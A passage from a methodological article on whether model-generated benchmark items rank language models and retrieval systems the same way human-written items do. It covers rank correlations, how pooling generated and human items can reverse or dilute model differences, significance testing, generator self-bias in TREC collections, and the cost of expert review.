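| GPT-4o | 69.8 (5th) | 84.1 (1st) | 61.7 (2nd) | 84.8 (2nd) |
| o3-mini | 72.4 (3rd) | 83.1 (2nd) | 74.3 (1st) | 90.9 (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 (1st) | 81.4 (3rd) | 50.5 (5th) | 74.6 (5th) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 (4th) | 76.3 (5th) | 57.9 (4th) | 75.8 (4th) |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions. The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where the rank correlation is −0.3 and GPT-4o went from last to first.

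Consistency is a stricter score that counts a group as correct only if the model answers every version in it correctly. In CondaQA, a group is one question asked about the original passage and its three edits, and in DROP it is a question and its edited form.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (generator) | 39.5 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
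| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 22.0 | 44.0 |

Llama is the exception to the finding that generated items are easier. It had the best consistency on the human version of CondaQA and the worst on the generated version.

### How much of the difference comes from the generator

The new CondaQA ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because the generated version had only 59 usable questions. For two models scoring around 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points if their errors are independent. The five scores on the generated questions span less than 8 points, so a different set of 59 could easily have ranked the models differently.

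The rise on DROP is far too large to be chance, but the human questions were unusually hard. They came from the small subset for which people had also written edits. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on these questions but 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. The human questions had also been selected for difficulty, because DROP annotators could submit a question only if an older reading model, BiDAF, failed to answer it. Gill and colleagues set no such condition for GPT-4 Turbo. CondaQA is the fairer test of difficulty, since scores on its human sample were close to those on the larger set from which it came. The average rise on CondaQA was 6.8 points.

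GPT-4 Turbo showed no consistent advantage on its own questions. Its score rose by 3.0 points on CondaQA, compared with an average of 7.8 for the other models, and by 22.5 on DROP, compared with 20.4. People supplied the answers, so the generator could not introduce wrong answer keys, which were the largest source of self-bias in the *SILENCER* experiments.

The reason the generated questions were easier is less clear. The human CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18, and many of the human ones set up a hypothetical situation that a reader has to work through. Gill and colleagues also suspect that their prompts made the questions simpler by breaking the task into small steps, which they did to keep the questions valid.

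### Generated questions that were harder

*YourBench* reports the opposite result. It generated multiple-choice versions of seven subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. It tested eight open models on both versions. Their average scores were lower on the generated questions but ranked the models in the same order (rank correlation 1.00).

The correlation over all 56 combinations of model and subject was only 0.30, mostly because subjects changed in difficulty, not because models changed rank. Social science went from one of the easiest subjects to one of the hardest, which lowers the overall correlation even if the models keep their order within it. Rank correlations within a subject, calculated from the published scores, are high. They are 0.81 for astronomy, 0.88 for social science, 0.92 for virology and 0.93 for world religions, though Llama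 3 70B fell from first to third in social science.

Nor were the questions harder throughout. Most models found the generated questions easier in virology, nutrition and anatomy. And where the questions did become harder, they did not separate a weak model from a strong one any better:

| Subject | Qwen 7B, human | Qwen2.5 72B, human | Gap | Qwen 7B, generated | Qwen2.5 72B, generated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
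| Astronomy | 57.9 | 93.4 | 35.5 | 60.6 | 77.5 | 16.9 |
| Social science | 80.1 | 91.0 | 10.9 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 5.7 |
| Virology | 44.0 | 56.0 | 12.0 | 54.8 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
| World religions | 70.2 | 90.6 | 20.5 | 49.4 | 57.6 | 8.1 |

The gap between these two models narrowed in all four subjects. With Llama 2 7B as the weak model, it narrowed in three and widened in virology. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated questions. The models may have lacked the same obscure facts, or many of the questions may have been faulty, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

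Generated questions can be as hard as demanding human ones, though this depends greatly on the method. Yuan and colleagues tested BenchMaker, which generates tests from a description of the task. They used GPT-4o mini as the generator and compared the generated tests with human ones on 21 models. On the hardest part of each test, the average error rate was 65.0% for generated mathematics questions and 65.2% for MATH. For language understanding, it was 64.2% for generated questions and 65.4% for MMLU-Pro.

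Simply asking the same generator for mathematics questions gave an error rate of 57.0% on the hardest part and a correlation with MATH of only 0.654. With more varied questions and better checks on the keys, the correlation rose to 0.851. The remaining steps, which made the questions harder, brought it to 0.931. These steps estimate a question's difficulty by having the generator answer it repeatedly and measuring the share of answers that differ from the key. The generator is then given some of the hardest questions and asked to write a harder one.

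The generator's answer can also differ from the answer key because the key is wrong, so a search for hard questions tends to collect wrongly keyed ones too. This may be why the estimated correctness of the keys fell from 0.987 to 0.922 as Yuan and colleagues added these steps, on a scale where MATH scores 1. A higher error rate among the tested models therefore does not by itself show that a test has become harder.

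### When only the generator sees the document

One argument for generated tests is that writing a question is easier than answering it. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) points out that a generator given a document only has to turn a stated fact into a question, while the test taker has to know the fact.

This difference in information disappears on reading tests such as CondaQA and DROP, because the test taker sees the passage too. The question itself then has to be hard, which may be partly why GPT-4 Turbo's versions were not. YourBench had this advantage because it generated its MMLU questions from documents. But BenchMaker used no documents and its questions were about as hard as those in the human tests, so documents are not essential.

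The argument is more convincing for answer keys than for discrimination. A document helps the generator record the right answer, but it does not indicate which facts separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the 13 generators that Majurski and Matuszek tried, wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Those scores correlated at only 0.28 with scores on the human questions.

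Other generators did much better. The human questions came from 12 existing datasets, with 100 passages from each, and the generators wrote their own questions from the same passages. When Majurski and Matuszek combined the questions of five generators, the resulting ranking of models correlated with the ranking from human questions at 0.91 for multiple choice and 0.61 for free text. They also generated questions from textbooks to match six subjects in MMLU-Pro, and found a rank correlation of 0.83. In a sample of 120 of these questions, 111 were well formed and had correct answers.

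Llama 4 Maverick had rewritten most of their human questions to make sense without the passage, and had supplied wrong options for the multiple-choice versions. Of the generators, it also produced the multiple-choice test that agreed best with the human ranking, at 0.92. Its role in preparing the human questions may have raised that agreement, but using two other models for the rewriting changed the results very little, so a strong effect is unlikely.

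Majurski and Matuszek also found that generated questions were usually longer than human ones, and that the generators that wrote the longest questions tended to produce the easiest tests. The generated CondaQA questions, however, were shorter than the human ones and still easier. The effect of length probably depends on what the extra words add. Naming the event, the place and the circumstances helps a model recall the answer, whereas a long hypothetical gives it more to work out.

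### High agreement with close models in the wrong order

Benchmark agreement is how closely two tests score or rank the same models, usually measured as a correlation. The correlation between BenchMaker and MMLU-Pro was 0.969 over 21 models. Two tests with a correlation this high can still rank the best models differently.

Suppose eight models take a human test and a generated one:

| Model | Human test | Generated test |
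|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 65 |
| E | 70 | 75 |
| F | 80 | 87 |
| G | 81 | 86 |
| H | 82 | 85 |

The score correlation is 0.999 and the rank correlation is 0.90, yet the generated test exactly reverses the order of the top three models. The five weaker models largely determine the correlations, and they are so far apart that almost any reasonable test would put them in the same order. With more models, the order of the top few affects the rank correlation even less. In a ranking of 21 models, reversing the top five still leaves a rank correlation of 0.974, slightly higher than BenchMaker's average of 0.967.

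A formula shows the same effect. If both tests measure the same ability, and each adds an independent error of the same size, the expected correlation is

r = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and e that of the errors. With errors of 2 points, models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points give a correlation of 0.98. For models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same two tests give 0.5.

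BenchMaker's 21 models ranged from Vicuna 7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to DeepSeek-V3. The eight in the MMLU comparison ranged from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen 72B and Qwen2.5 7B scored only about a quarter of a point apart on the generated questions, and each average had a standard error of about one point, so the perfect ranking was partly luck. Wide gaps may also explain why the three frontier models in the translation study agreed about much weaker ones.

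Wrong keys, too, matter most when models are close. Yuan and colleagues argue that wrong keys cannot change which of two models is better, but their proof assumes that both models match the wrong keys equally often. Without that assumption, the expected difference between the scores of models A and B is

(1 − w) × (a_A − a_B) + w × (m_A − m_B)

where a is a model's accuracy on correctly keyed items, and w and m are again the share of wrong keys and the share of them that the model matches. Let w be 0.075, the share of faulty items that Yuan and colleagues found when they checked 80 by hand, although half of those had confusing questions and not wrong keys. If A is 2 points more accurate but matches 30 percentage points fewer of the wrong keys, the difference is

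0.925 × 0.02 − 0.075 × 0.30 = −0.004

and B comes out ahead. If A were 20 points more accurate, it would still lead by about 16.

### An independent test of the agreement claim

*SHELF* (Bommarito, September 2026) used documents instead of questions to test the claim that generated material can reproduce the rankings obtained with human-written material. Twenty-five language models wrote 62,899 documents on assigned Library of Congress subjects. Bommarito then ranked 24 embedding models by how well a simple classifier could identify a document's subject from their embeddings, and compared this ranking with results on two collections of real text.

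| Collections compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generated documents and Project Gutenberg books | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Generated documents and library catalogue records | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Project Gutenberg books and library catalogue records | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The two real collections agreed with each other better than either did with the generated documents, but the intervals overlap, so this difference may not be real. Bommarito repeated the comparison with three other kinds of subject task, and all the correlations met a threshold of 0.6 set in advance. They still met it when Bommarito removed three weak models, but the lowest fell to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. The rankings were therefore broadly right, but there is considerable doubt about the better models because the interval is so wide.

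An early, incomplete run shows how much the choice of models affects rank correlations. Among the first nine models to finish, mostly small and cheap ones, the rank correlation between identifying a document's subject and identifying its genre was 0.450. With all 24 models, it was 0.815. The small number of models in the early run and their narrow range of ability may each explain part of the change.

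The scores themselves did not carry over to real documents. A word-frequency classifier trained on generated documents scored 0.88 out of 1 on generated documents but only 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages. In their first 200 words, generated documents named their own subject three times as often as real ones did. Removing the words that named the subject, along with others related to the labels, lowered the average score by about 3 points but hardly changed the ranking.

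### Agreement depends on what is compared

The same generated questions can be reliable for one decision and unreliable for another. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that find passages in a document collection and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. They used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega, each with about 100 human questions and 100 GPT-4o questions.

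One experiment compared four retrieval settings, such as supplying one, five or ten passages, using the same answering model throughout. The human and generated questions mostly ranked these settings alike. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.84 with BLEU, a score based on words shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to that answer. Four settings form only six pairs, so a single pair ordered differently lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

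In the other experiment, they kept retrieval fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with seven billion parameters. The models' rankings often differed between the two kinds of question, and tau was negative for some datasets and measures.

van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-4o's questions were generally simpler and more specific than those of real users, and its reference answers may have favoured its own style when GPT-4o was also one of the models compared. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that do not use a reference answer. The retrieval settings were probably easier to rank in any case. More passages usually gave better answers, so even a crude test could recover most of the order.

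The generated questions failed to reveal one problem with retrieval. When GPT-4o wrote the questions, supplying one passage worked about as well as supplying several, on a measure of whether the system placed useful passages first. On most of the human sets, supplying one passage did clearly worse. GPT-4o had written each question from one document, so one passage was often enough to answer it, while people's questions more often needed several. A developer relying on the generated set could therefore underestimate how hard retrieval would be for real users' questions.

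These results are discouraging for developers of specialised models, who usually want to compare different answering models. But the results come from four or five systems and about 100 questions per set, which is too few to show how often a generated test would lead developers to pick the wrong model.

### Using a generated test as the standard

All of these comparisons need a human test, which small fields often lack. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) instead used a generated test as the standard, after checking it against a human one in a single field.

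They wanted to validate a pipeline that makes tests from scientific papers without using a language model to write them. The pipeline extracts keywords from the abstracts, finds related sentences in the papers, and cuts each sentence off just before a technical term. The model being tested has to predict that term. Its score is the average position of the correct term in its list of likely continuations, calculated over many sentences after removing the extremes.

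Sharma and colleagues made an expert test on artificial intelligence, consisting of 281 incomplete sentences from a textbook. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote another test from 20 of the pipeline's keywords. Across six models, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.91. Sharma and colleagues took this as evidence that Claude's tests could stand in for expert tests, and used them as the standard in all their later experiments, which included physics, biology and economics.

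With only six models, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.99 under the usual assumptions. The models were also small and from different generations, so their wide range of ability may have made agreement more likely.

Even if 0.91 is accurate for artificial intelligence, it may not hold in economics. If x is the correlation between the expert test and Claude's test, and y the correlation between Claude's test and the pipeline, then the correlation between the expert test and the pipeline over the same models is at least

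xy − √((1 − x²)(1 − y²))

With correlations of x = 0.91 and y = 0.97, the third correlation must be at least 0.78, so the indirect argument would work well. Nobody has measured x in economics. If it were only 0.60 there and y stayed the same, the minimum would fall to 0.39.

Claude's test is not independent of the pipeline either, because Claude wrote its sentences about the pipeline's own keywords. If those keywords missed an important part of economics, both tests would miss it and could still agree. The expert test in artificial intelligence, the only field with a human standard, came from a textbook and did not depend on the keywords. The pipeline's correlation with the expert test was 0.99, higher than that of Claude's test, the substitute for a human standard.

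Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they validated Claude's test in only one field, but regard the consistent patterns elsewhere as support for using it more widely. For example, versions of Llama 2 7B trained further on material close to artificial intelligence did better on the artificial intelligence tests than versions trained on unrelated fields. That result is sensible, and the other comparisons of generated and human tests described here did not include language models specialised in a field. But the specialised models were assessed with Claude's test, while the comparison with experts used six general models. It therefore does not show whether Claude's questions rank specialised models as an expert's would.

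## How mixing the items changes the overall score

Two models can rank differently on a pooled score of generated and human-annotated items than on the human-annotated items alone. Pooling can also make a clear difference between models look like noise. Arithmetic alone can produce both effects, even if the answer keys are correct and neither model is related to GPT-4.

### The pooled score as a weighted sum

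Suppose a test has n items, of which n_G are generated, n_E extracted from documents and n_H written by people. If s_G(M), s_E(M) and s_H(M) are model M's average scores on the three groups, its pooled score is

P(M) = w_G × s_G(M) + w_E × s_E(M) + w_H × s_H(M)

where each weight is the group's share of the items, so w_G = n_G ÷ n. The gap between two models is the same weighted sum of their gaps:

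P(A) − P(B) = w_G × [s_G(A) − s_G(B)] + w_E × [s_E(A) − s_E(B)] + w_H × [s_H(A) − s_H(B)]

If model A scores higher than model B in every group of items, it also scores higher overall, provided both models answered the same items. If a developer leaves out questions that a model refused, the groups can have different weights for the two models, and A can then score lower overall despite leading in every group. If A leads in one group and B in another, their overall order depends on how much weight each group has.

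Few developers deliberately choose how much weight each kind of item gets. The weights usually depend on how easy the items are to obtain. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents and collected another 322 from a survey of students, but only 165 of the student questions had an answer on a fixed page. They describe the generated questions as "essentially free", while the number of student questions depended on how many students replied. If the generated questions were pooled with the 165 usable student questions, they would carry 92% of the weight.

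Expert checking has a similar drawback. Manivannan, Jafari and colleagues (2024) had climate scientists validate 566 generated questions for *ClimaQA*, a climate science test, and released another 3,000 without expert validation. They kept the two sets apart, but if they were pooled, the validated questions would count for only 16% of the score. *CyberMetric* has 10,000 questions, and the larger of its two fully validated subsets has 500. If experts must approve every item, the test shrinks instead. *TeleTables* (2026), a test on tables in telecommunications standards, started with 3,000 generated questions. An automatic filter passed 1,412 of them, and eight experts accepted 817.

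A test set built from older ones can also inherit its weighting from them. *TeleResilienceBench* (2026) combines 818 items from seven telecommunications sets. The largest share comes from TeleQnA, whose questions GPT-3.5 wrote. The paper warns that treating the seven as a single test would hide differences in how models fail.

### When the order reverses

Take a test with 700 generated and 300 human items:

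| | Generated (700) | Human (300) | Pooled (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 81.0% |
| Model B | 84% | 70% | 79.8% |
| A's lead | +6 | −10 | +1.2 |

A leads on the pooled score, although B is 10 points better on the human items. If g is the generated share, A's pooled lead in points is

6g − 10(1 − g) = 16g − 10

which is zero when g is 0.625. A wins if more than 62.5% of the items are generated, and B wins if fewer are. With 300 human items, the models tie at exactly 500 generated ones. A developer who had stopped the generator at 400 questions would have reported B ahead by 0.9 points, with the same models and the same human items.

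A may be the better choice if users mostly ask questions like the generated ones, so the ranking on the human-annotated items is not automatically the right one. Developers who know what users ask can reweight the groups to match, since the number of items in each group does not show how often users ask that kind of question.

Kucia and Gawlik's results come close to a reversal. They compared a dense search, which matches texts by meaning, with a hybrid that also matches keywords. They measured the share of questions for which the right page appeared in the first five search results.

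| | Generated (1,851) | Students' (165) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid search | 0.896 | 0.527 | 0.866 |
| Dense search | 0.849 | 0.545 | 0.824 |

The hybrid scores four points higher than dense search on the pooled questions, though Kucia and Gawlik did not report pooled figures. It would stay ahead as long as generated questions made up more than 28% of the pool. On the students' questions, dense search leads by three questions out of 165, which is not evidence that it is better. But there is no sign that keyword matching helped on these questions either, and the hybrid took 2.70 seconds per question instead of 1.57. Kucia and Gawlik attribute the hybrid's advantage on the generated questions to the length of those questions, which average 15.7 words against the students' 6.8 and so give a keyword search more to match.

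### When a real difference is diluted

Pooling the items can also shrink the gap between two models without changing their ranking. Suppose both models score 95% on the 700 generated items, perhaps because these are easier, and 70% and 60% on the 300 human ones. The pooled scores are 87.5% and 84.5%, so the 10-point gap on the human items shrinks to 3 points overall.

The extra items might be expected to make up for this by adding precision. They don't. The usual test, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls unpaired, divides the gap by its standard error:

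z = (p_A − p_B) ÷ √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n]

Here p_A and p_B are the two models' accuracies. A z above 1.96 conventionally counts as significant at the 5% level. On the human items alone,

z = 0.10 ÷ √[(0.210 + 0.240)/300] = 2.6

and on the whole pool,

z = 0.03 ÷ √[(0.109 + 0.131)/1,000] = 1.9

A developer who used only the 300 human items would conclude that the models differ, but would not conclude this after adding 700 easy generated items. Adding 3,000 easy items instead of 700 would reduce z to 1.4.

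Part of the loss occurs because the formula treats all 1,000 items as one random sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that parts of a benchmark with different tasks should be analysed separately for this reason. Calculating a standard error within each group and combining these errors using the group weights raises z to 2.1. The rest of the loss remains because the generated items add noise from both models' occasional mistakes but nothing to the gap.

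### What paired tests can and cannot repair

Miller recommends a paired test, which compares the two models item by item. For closed questions, let b be the number of items that only A answers correctly and c the number that only B does. The standard error of the gap is then

√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] ÷ n}

Suppose that on the human-annotated items, model A is right and model B wrong 50 times, while B is right and A wrong 20 times. Suppose also that on the generated items, each of these outcomes occurs 17 times.

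| Items | Gap | Unpaired z | Paired z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 human | 10 points | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| All 1,000 | 3 points | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The paired test detects the difference even in the pool, though less clearly than on the human items. If the models had agreed on every generated item, the paired z for the pool would have been 3.6, almost as high as on the human items alone. Pairing therefore corrects for items that both models get right, but not for items on which they differ by chance.

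The example's disagreement rates are realistic. Wang (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models was about equal to the variance of one model's score, p(1 − p), which is roughly half the value used in the unpaired formula. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference for a model with 50% accuracy is 11 points with an unpaired test and 8 with a paired one. It falls to between 2 and 4 points if each model also answers every question many times and the answers are averaged. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such comparisons.

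A paired test cannot correct a reversal. In the earlier example, it would only make A's 1.2-point lead more certain. To show that B leads on the human items, the developer must report the score for each provenance, with the number of items and a standard error.

The standard errors should also account for questions that share a text. These are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the text may miss all of them. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, where many questions share a passage, the standard error tripled. Generated sets often have the same structure, such as the astronomy test, which has five questions per review article. Some human-written sets do too, such as the one in Warsaw, where a quarter of the usable student questions concerned the academic calendar.

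With few human items, the usual confidence interval is also too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions in a set correctly, the usual interval has zero width, as if its accuracy were known to be exactly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% in this case.

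### The TREC 2023 collection

Search researchers have built a mixed test set whose parts can be scored separately. In TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, research groups submit results from their search systems. In the 2023 Deep Learning track, the systems ranked passages from a corpus of 138 million, and NIST assessors graded the passages for relevance.

*Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set that combines real queries from Bing users with queries from GPT-4 and a version of T5, a much smaller language model. The models wrote their queries from randomly chosen passages. The assessors rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages.

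| Source | Queries considered | Queries kept | Weight in the pool | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing users | 147 | 51 | 62% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 18 | 22% | 10.7 |
| T5 | 48 | 13 | 16% | 5.7 |

The weight of each kind of query in the overall score depends on how many the assessors considered and kept, not on what people search for. The T5 queries were as short as real ones because the organisers had picked them to match the length of the previous year's queries.

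Craswell and colleagues found that scores on the whole collection were very close to scores on the real queries alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the real queries make up 62% of the collection. If the systems' scores on real and generated queries were completely unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between the pool and the real queries would still be

0.62 ÷ √(0.62² + 0.38²) = 0.85

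Comparing the generated queries with the real ones avoids this problem. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, did so for 31 of the submitted systems and found a Kendall's tau of 0.815 between the two rankings. If there were no ties, the two kinds of query ranked 43 of the 465 possible pairs of systems in opposite orders. The track overview gives a tau of 0.849 for all 35 submissions, which fits 45 such reversals among 595 pairs. The four extra submissions had low scores, so they were mostly easy to rank, and including them raised the agreement without making the close comparisons any more reliable.

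This agreement depended on grading many passages for each query, but the grading did not have to be done by people. When Rahmani and colleagues counted only the passage from which a query had been generated as relevant, tau fell to 0.157. Many other passages can also be good results for that query, and a test that accepts only the source passage penalises systems for finding them. When GPT-4 graded the passages instead of people, tau was 0.857.

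### Did GPT-4's queries favour GPT systems?

Rahmani and colleagues grouped systems by whether they used GPT models, T5 models, both or neither, and plotted their scores on generated and real test collections. They concluded in 2024 that the generated collection showed "little to no bias" towards systems based on language models. Every type of system scored higher on the generated collection. They stressed that they had only one generated collection to study.

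Craswell and colleagues interpret the plots slightly differently. They report no clear evidence of bias in their abstract, but say in their analysis that GPT-4's queries led to slight overestimates of GPT-based systems. T5's queries showed almost no bias towards T5-based systems and were harder than real queries for all types of system. The 2024 plots probably show higher scores on T5's queries because they appear to combine generated queries with GPT-4's grades, which were more generous than the assessors'.

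Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues reanalysed the collection in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) and were less reassuring. They describe GPT-4-based systems as "consistently favored" when GPT-4 wrote the queries or supplied the grades, again on the basis of plots. Agreement between rankings was moderate to high, and they concluded that the bias matters more for a system's absolute score than for comparisons between systems.

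They also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same system. It predicts a system's score on a query from the system's type, the grader (GPT-4 or a person), whether GPT-4 wrote the query, and features such as the query's length and difficulty. These are the coefficients relevant to GPT-4's role, for NDCG and average precision (MAP). Both measure how early the relevant passages appear, on a scale from 0 to 1.

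| Term | MAP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.030 | +0.059 |
| GPT-4 graded the passages | +0.069 | +0.207 |
| GPT-4 graded, and the system uses GPT | +0.032 | +0.018 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 graded, and GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.026 | −0.040 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query, and the system uses GPT | not in the model | not in the model |

With human grading, NDCG scores were 0.059 higher on GPT-4's queries than on the real and T5 queries combined, after adjustment for the other features. The model adds the same 0.059 to the scores of GPT-based systems and keyword search, so it does not affect comparisons between them. Only the term in the last row could show whether GPT-4's queries favour GPT-based systems, and the published model does not include it. The significant MAP coefficient of 0.032 is for GPT-4 as a grader, not as a query writer.

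Even the rise of 0.059 is less certain than its reported standard error of 0.013 suggests. The model has 5,740 observations, which equals 82 queries times 35 systems times two graders, but only 18 of the queries came from GPT-4. It allows for some systems being better than others in ways the other terms miss, but makes no such allowance for queries. If the queries' average scores still varied with a standard deviation of 0.15 after the adjustments, the standard error would be about

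0.15 × √(1/18 + 1/64) = 0.04

and the rise could easily be due to which 18 queries survived.

### Two human sources that disagree

A later TREC collection shows that "human" can be too broad a label when reporting separate scores for human-written and model-written items. It tests tip-of-the-tongue searches, in which someone describes a film, person or thing whose name they cannot recall. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes 172 requests from a film forum and 150 that NIST assessors wrote after recognising a picture but failing to name it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B wrote another 150 each.

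| Sources compared | Kendall's tau over the submitted systems |
|---|---|
| Generated and forum | 0.847 |
| Generated and assessors | 0.737 |
| Forum and assessors | 0.703 |

The two human sources agreed less with each other than with the generated requests. This may be partly because the forum requests were all about films, while the assessors also described celebrities and landmarks. Some of the assessors' requests were also very easy for most systems. A single human score for this collection would average two groups that differ at least as much as human and generated requests do.

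### A direct test for favouritism

The term missing from the TREC model is easy to add, and it works for any mixed set. Let G be 1 for an item from the generator and 0 for a human item, and let R be 1 for a model related to the generator and 0 for any other. The score of model M on item i is then

score = β₀ + β₁ × G + β₂ × R + β₃ × (G × R) + uᵢ + v_M + error

where uᵢ allows some items to be harder than others and v_M allows some models to be better than others. β₁ is how much easier the generated items are for unrelated models, and β₂ is how much better the related models are on human items. β₃ is the extra advantage that related models have on generated items, and it is the only one of the three that measures favouritism.

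With just two models, A related to the generator and B not, β₃ is a difference between two gaps:

β₃ = [s_G(A) − s_G(B)] − [s_H(A) − s_H(B)]

This comparison is the same as the one in the two-generator check described earlier, except that human items replace the rival's test. In the reversal example, the difference is 6 − (−10) = 16 points.

A positive β₃ does not prove circularity, because model A may just be better at recalling facts and the generated items may require more recall. The test needs several related and several unrelated models, since with only one related model, the effect of the relationship can't be separated from that model's individual strengths. The regression should then also let the advantage on generated items vary by model. Otherwise, thousands of answers from a few models would be counted as independent evidence. Scores near 100% on the generated items would leave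 almost no room for an advantage to show.

### Why a few human items are not enough

The human items usually limit how small an effect this test can detect. For two models, the standard error of β₃ is

√(V_G/n_G + V_H/n_H)

where V_G and V_H are the variances of the item-by-item difference between the models. By Wang's rule of thumb, they are about 0.11 and 0.23 in the reversal example. Miller's formula for planning a test gives the smallest effect that it would detect four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, as 2.8 standard errors. With 700 generated items, the results are:

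| Human items | Smallest detectable β₃ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 300 | 8.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.5 points |

Yuan and colleagues measured an average self-bias of roughly 4 to 7 points, which a test with 300 human items would probably miss. Adding generated items would barely help, because even with an unlimited number of them, the smallest effect detectable with 300 human items is 7.7 points. Detecting 5 points with 700 generated items would take about 1,450 human ones, far more than most specialised test sets have. A non-significant result with 50 or 100 human items is therefore not evidence that models related to the generator have no advantage.

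The TREC collection is smaller still. Suppose the lead of GPT-based systems over the others varied from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.2 in NDCG. With 18 GPT-4 queries and 51 real ones, the smallest detectable β₃ would be

2.8 × 0.2 × √(1/18 + 1/51) = 0.15

which is the distance between the best submission and the fifteenth. Adding the missing term to the published model would have tested the right question, but it could have detected only a very large bias.

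Having each model answer every question several times can recover some precision without new human items. In Miller's worked example, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference between two models of 13.2 points if each model answers every question once. If each answers ten times and the scores are averaged, the detectable difference falls to 7.5 points. The benefit depends on how much a model's answers vary between attempts, and repetition cannot make up for having too few different questions.

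## What human-annotated items add and where they fail

Expert time is the scarcest resource in building a mixed test set, so developers have to choose how to use it. Experts can do five jobs, each of which removes a different bias.

| What people do | What it removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct keys | Wrong keys that match the generator's own mistakes | Topics, wording, most wrong options |
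| Write reference answers | The generator's errors, terms and level of detail in the answer | Topics, wording of the question, the judge model's preferences |
| Reword questions | The generator's phrasing | Topics and keys |
| Choose what to ask | The generator's preference for certain topics | Wording and keys, if a model still writes the item |
| Write the whole item | All of the above | Contamination, the judge's preferences, people's own mistakes |

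The *SILENCER* experiments suggest starting with the answer keys to stop a test from favouring its generator, since the keys contributed far more to self-bias than wording or topics did. Topics still matter because a test that favours no model can cover very little of what practitioners need to know, and correcting the keys will not fix that.

### Expert review of every question

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, report an unusually thorough review of generated questions. To build their test, CSEBenchmark, they took 345 knowledge points from three public guides to learning cybersecurity and found a source text for each. GPT-4 Turbo listed the topics in each text and wrote five multiple-choice questions per topic. Removing near-duplicates left 11,468 questions.

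Annotators with cybersecurity expertise then answered every question without seeing the source text, in case it was wrong. When an annotator's answer differed from the key, a senior expert reviewed the question. The process took 672 hours, about three and a half minutes per question, and identified 1,726 faulty items, 15% of the total.

| Fault | Questions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Barely relevant to the knowledge point | 397 | Removed |
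| Wrong key | 384 | New key |
| More than one correct option | 298 | New wrong options from a language model |
| Missing context | 261 | Context added |
| Wrong options too obvious | 216 | New wrong options from a language model |
| No correct option | 149 | New correct option |
| Duplicate, or the wrong type of question | 21 | Removed |

Of these questions, 831 (7.2%) had a wrong answer key, more than one correct option, or no correct option. The corrections took another 100 hours and left 11,050 questions. Generating the questions had cost $234.50. At an assumed $30 an hour, the 772 hours of human work would have cost about $23,000, roughly a hundred times as much.

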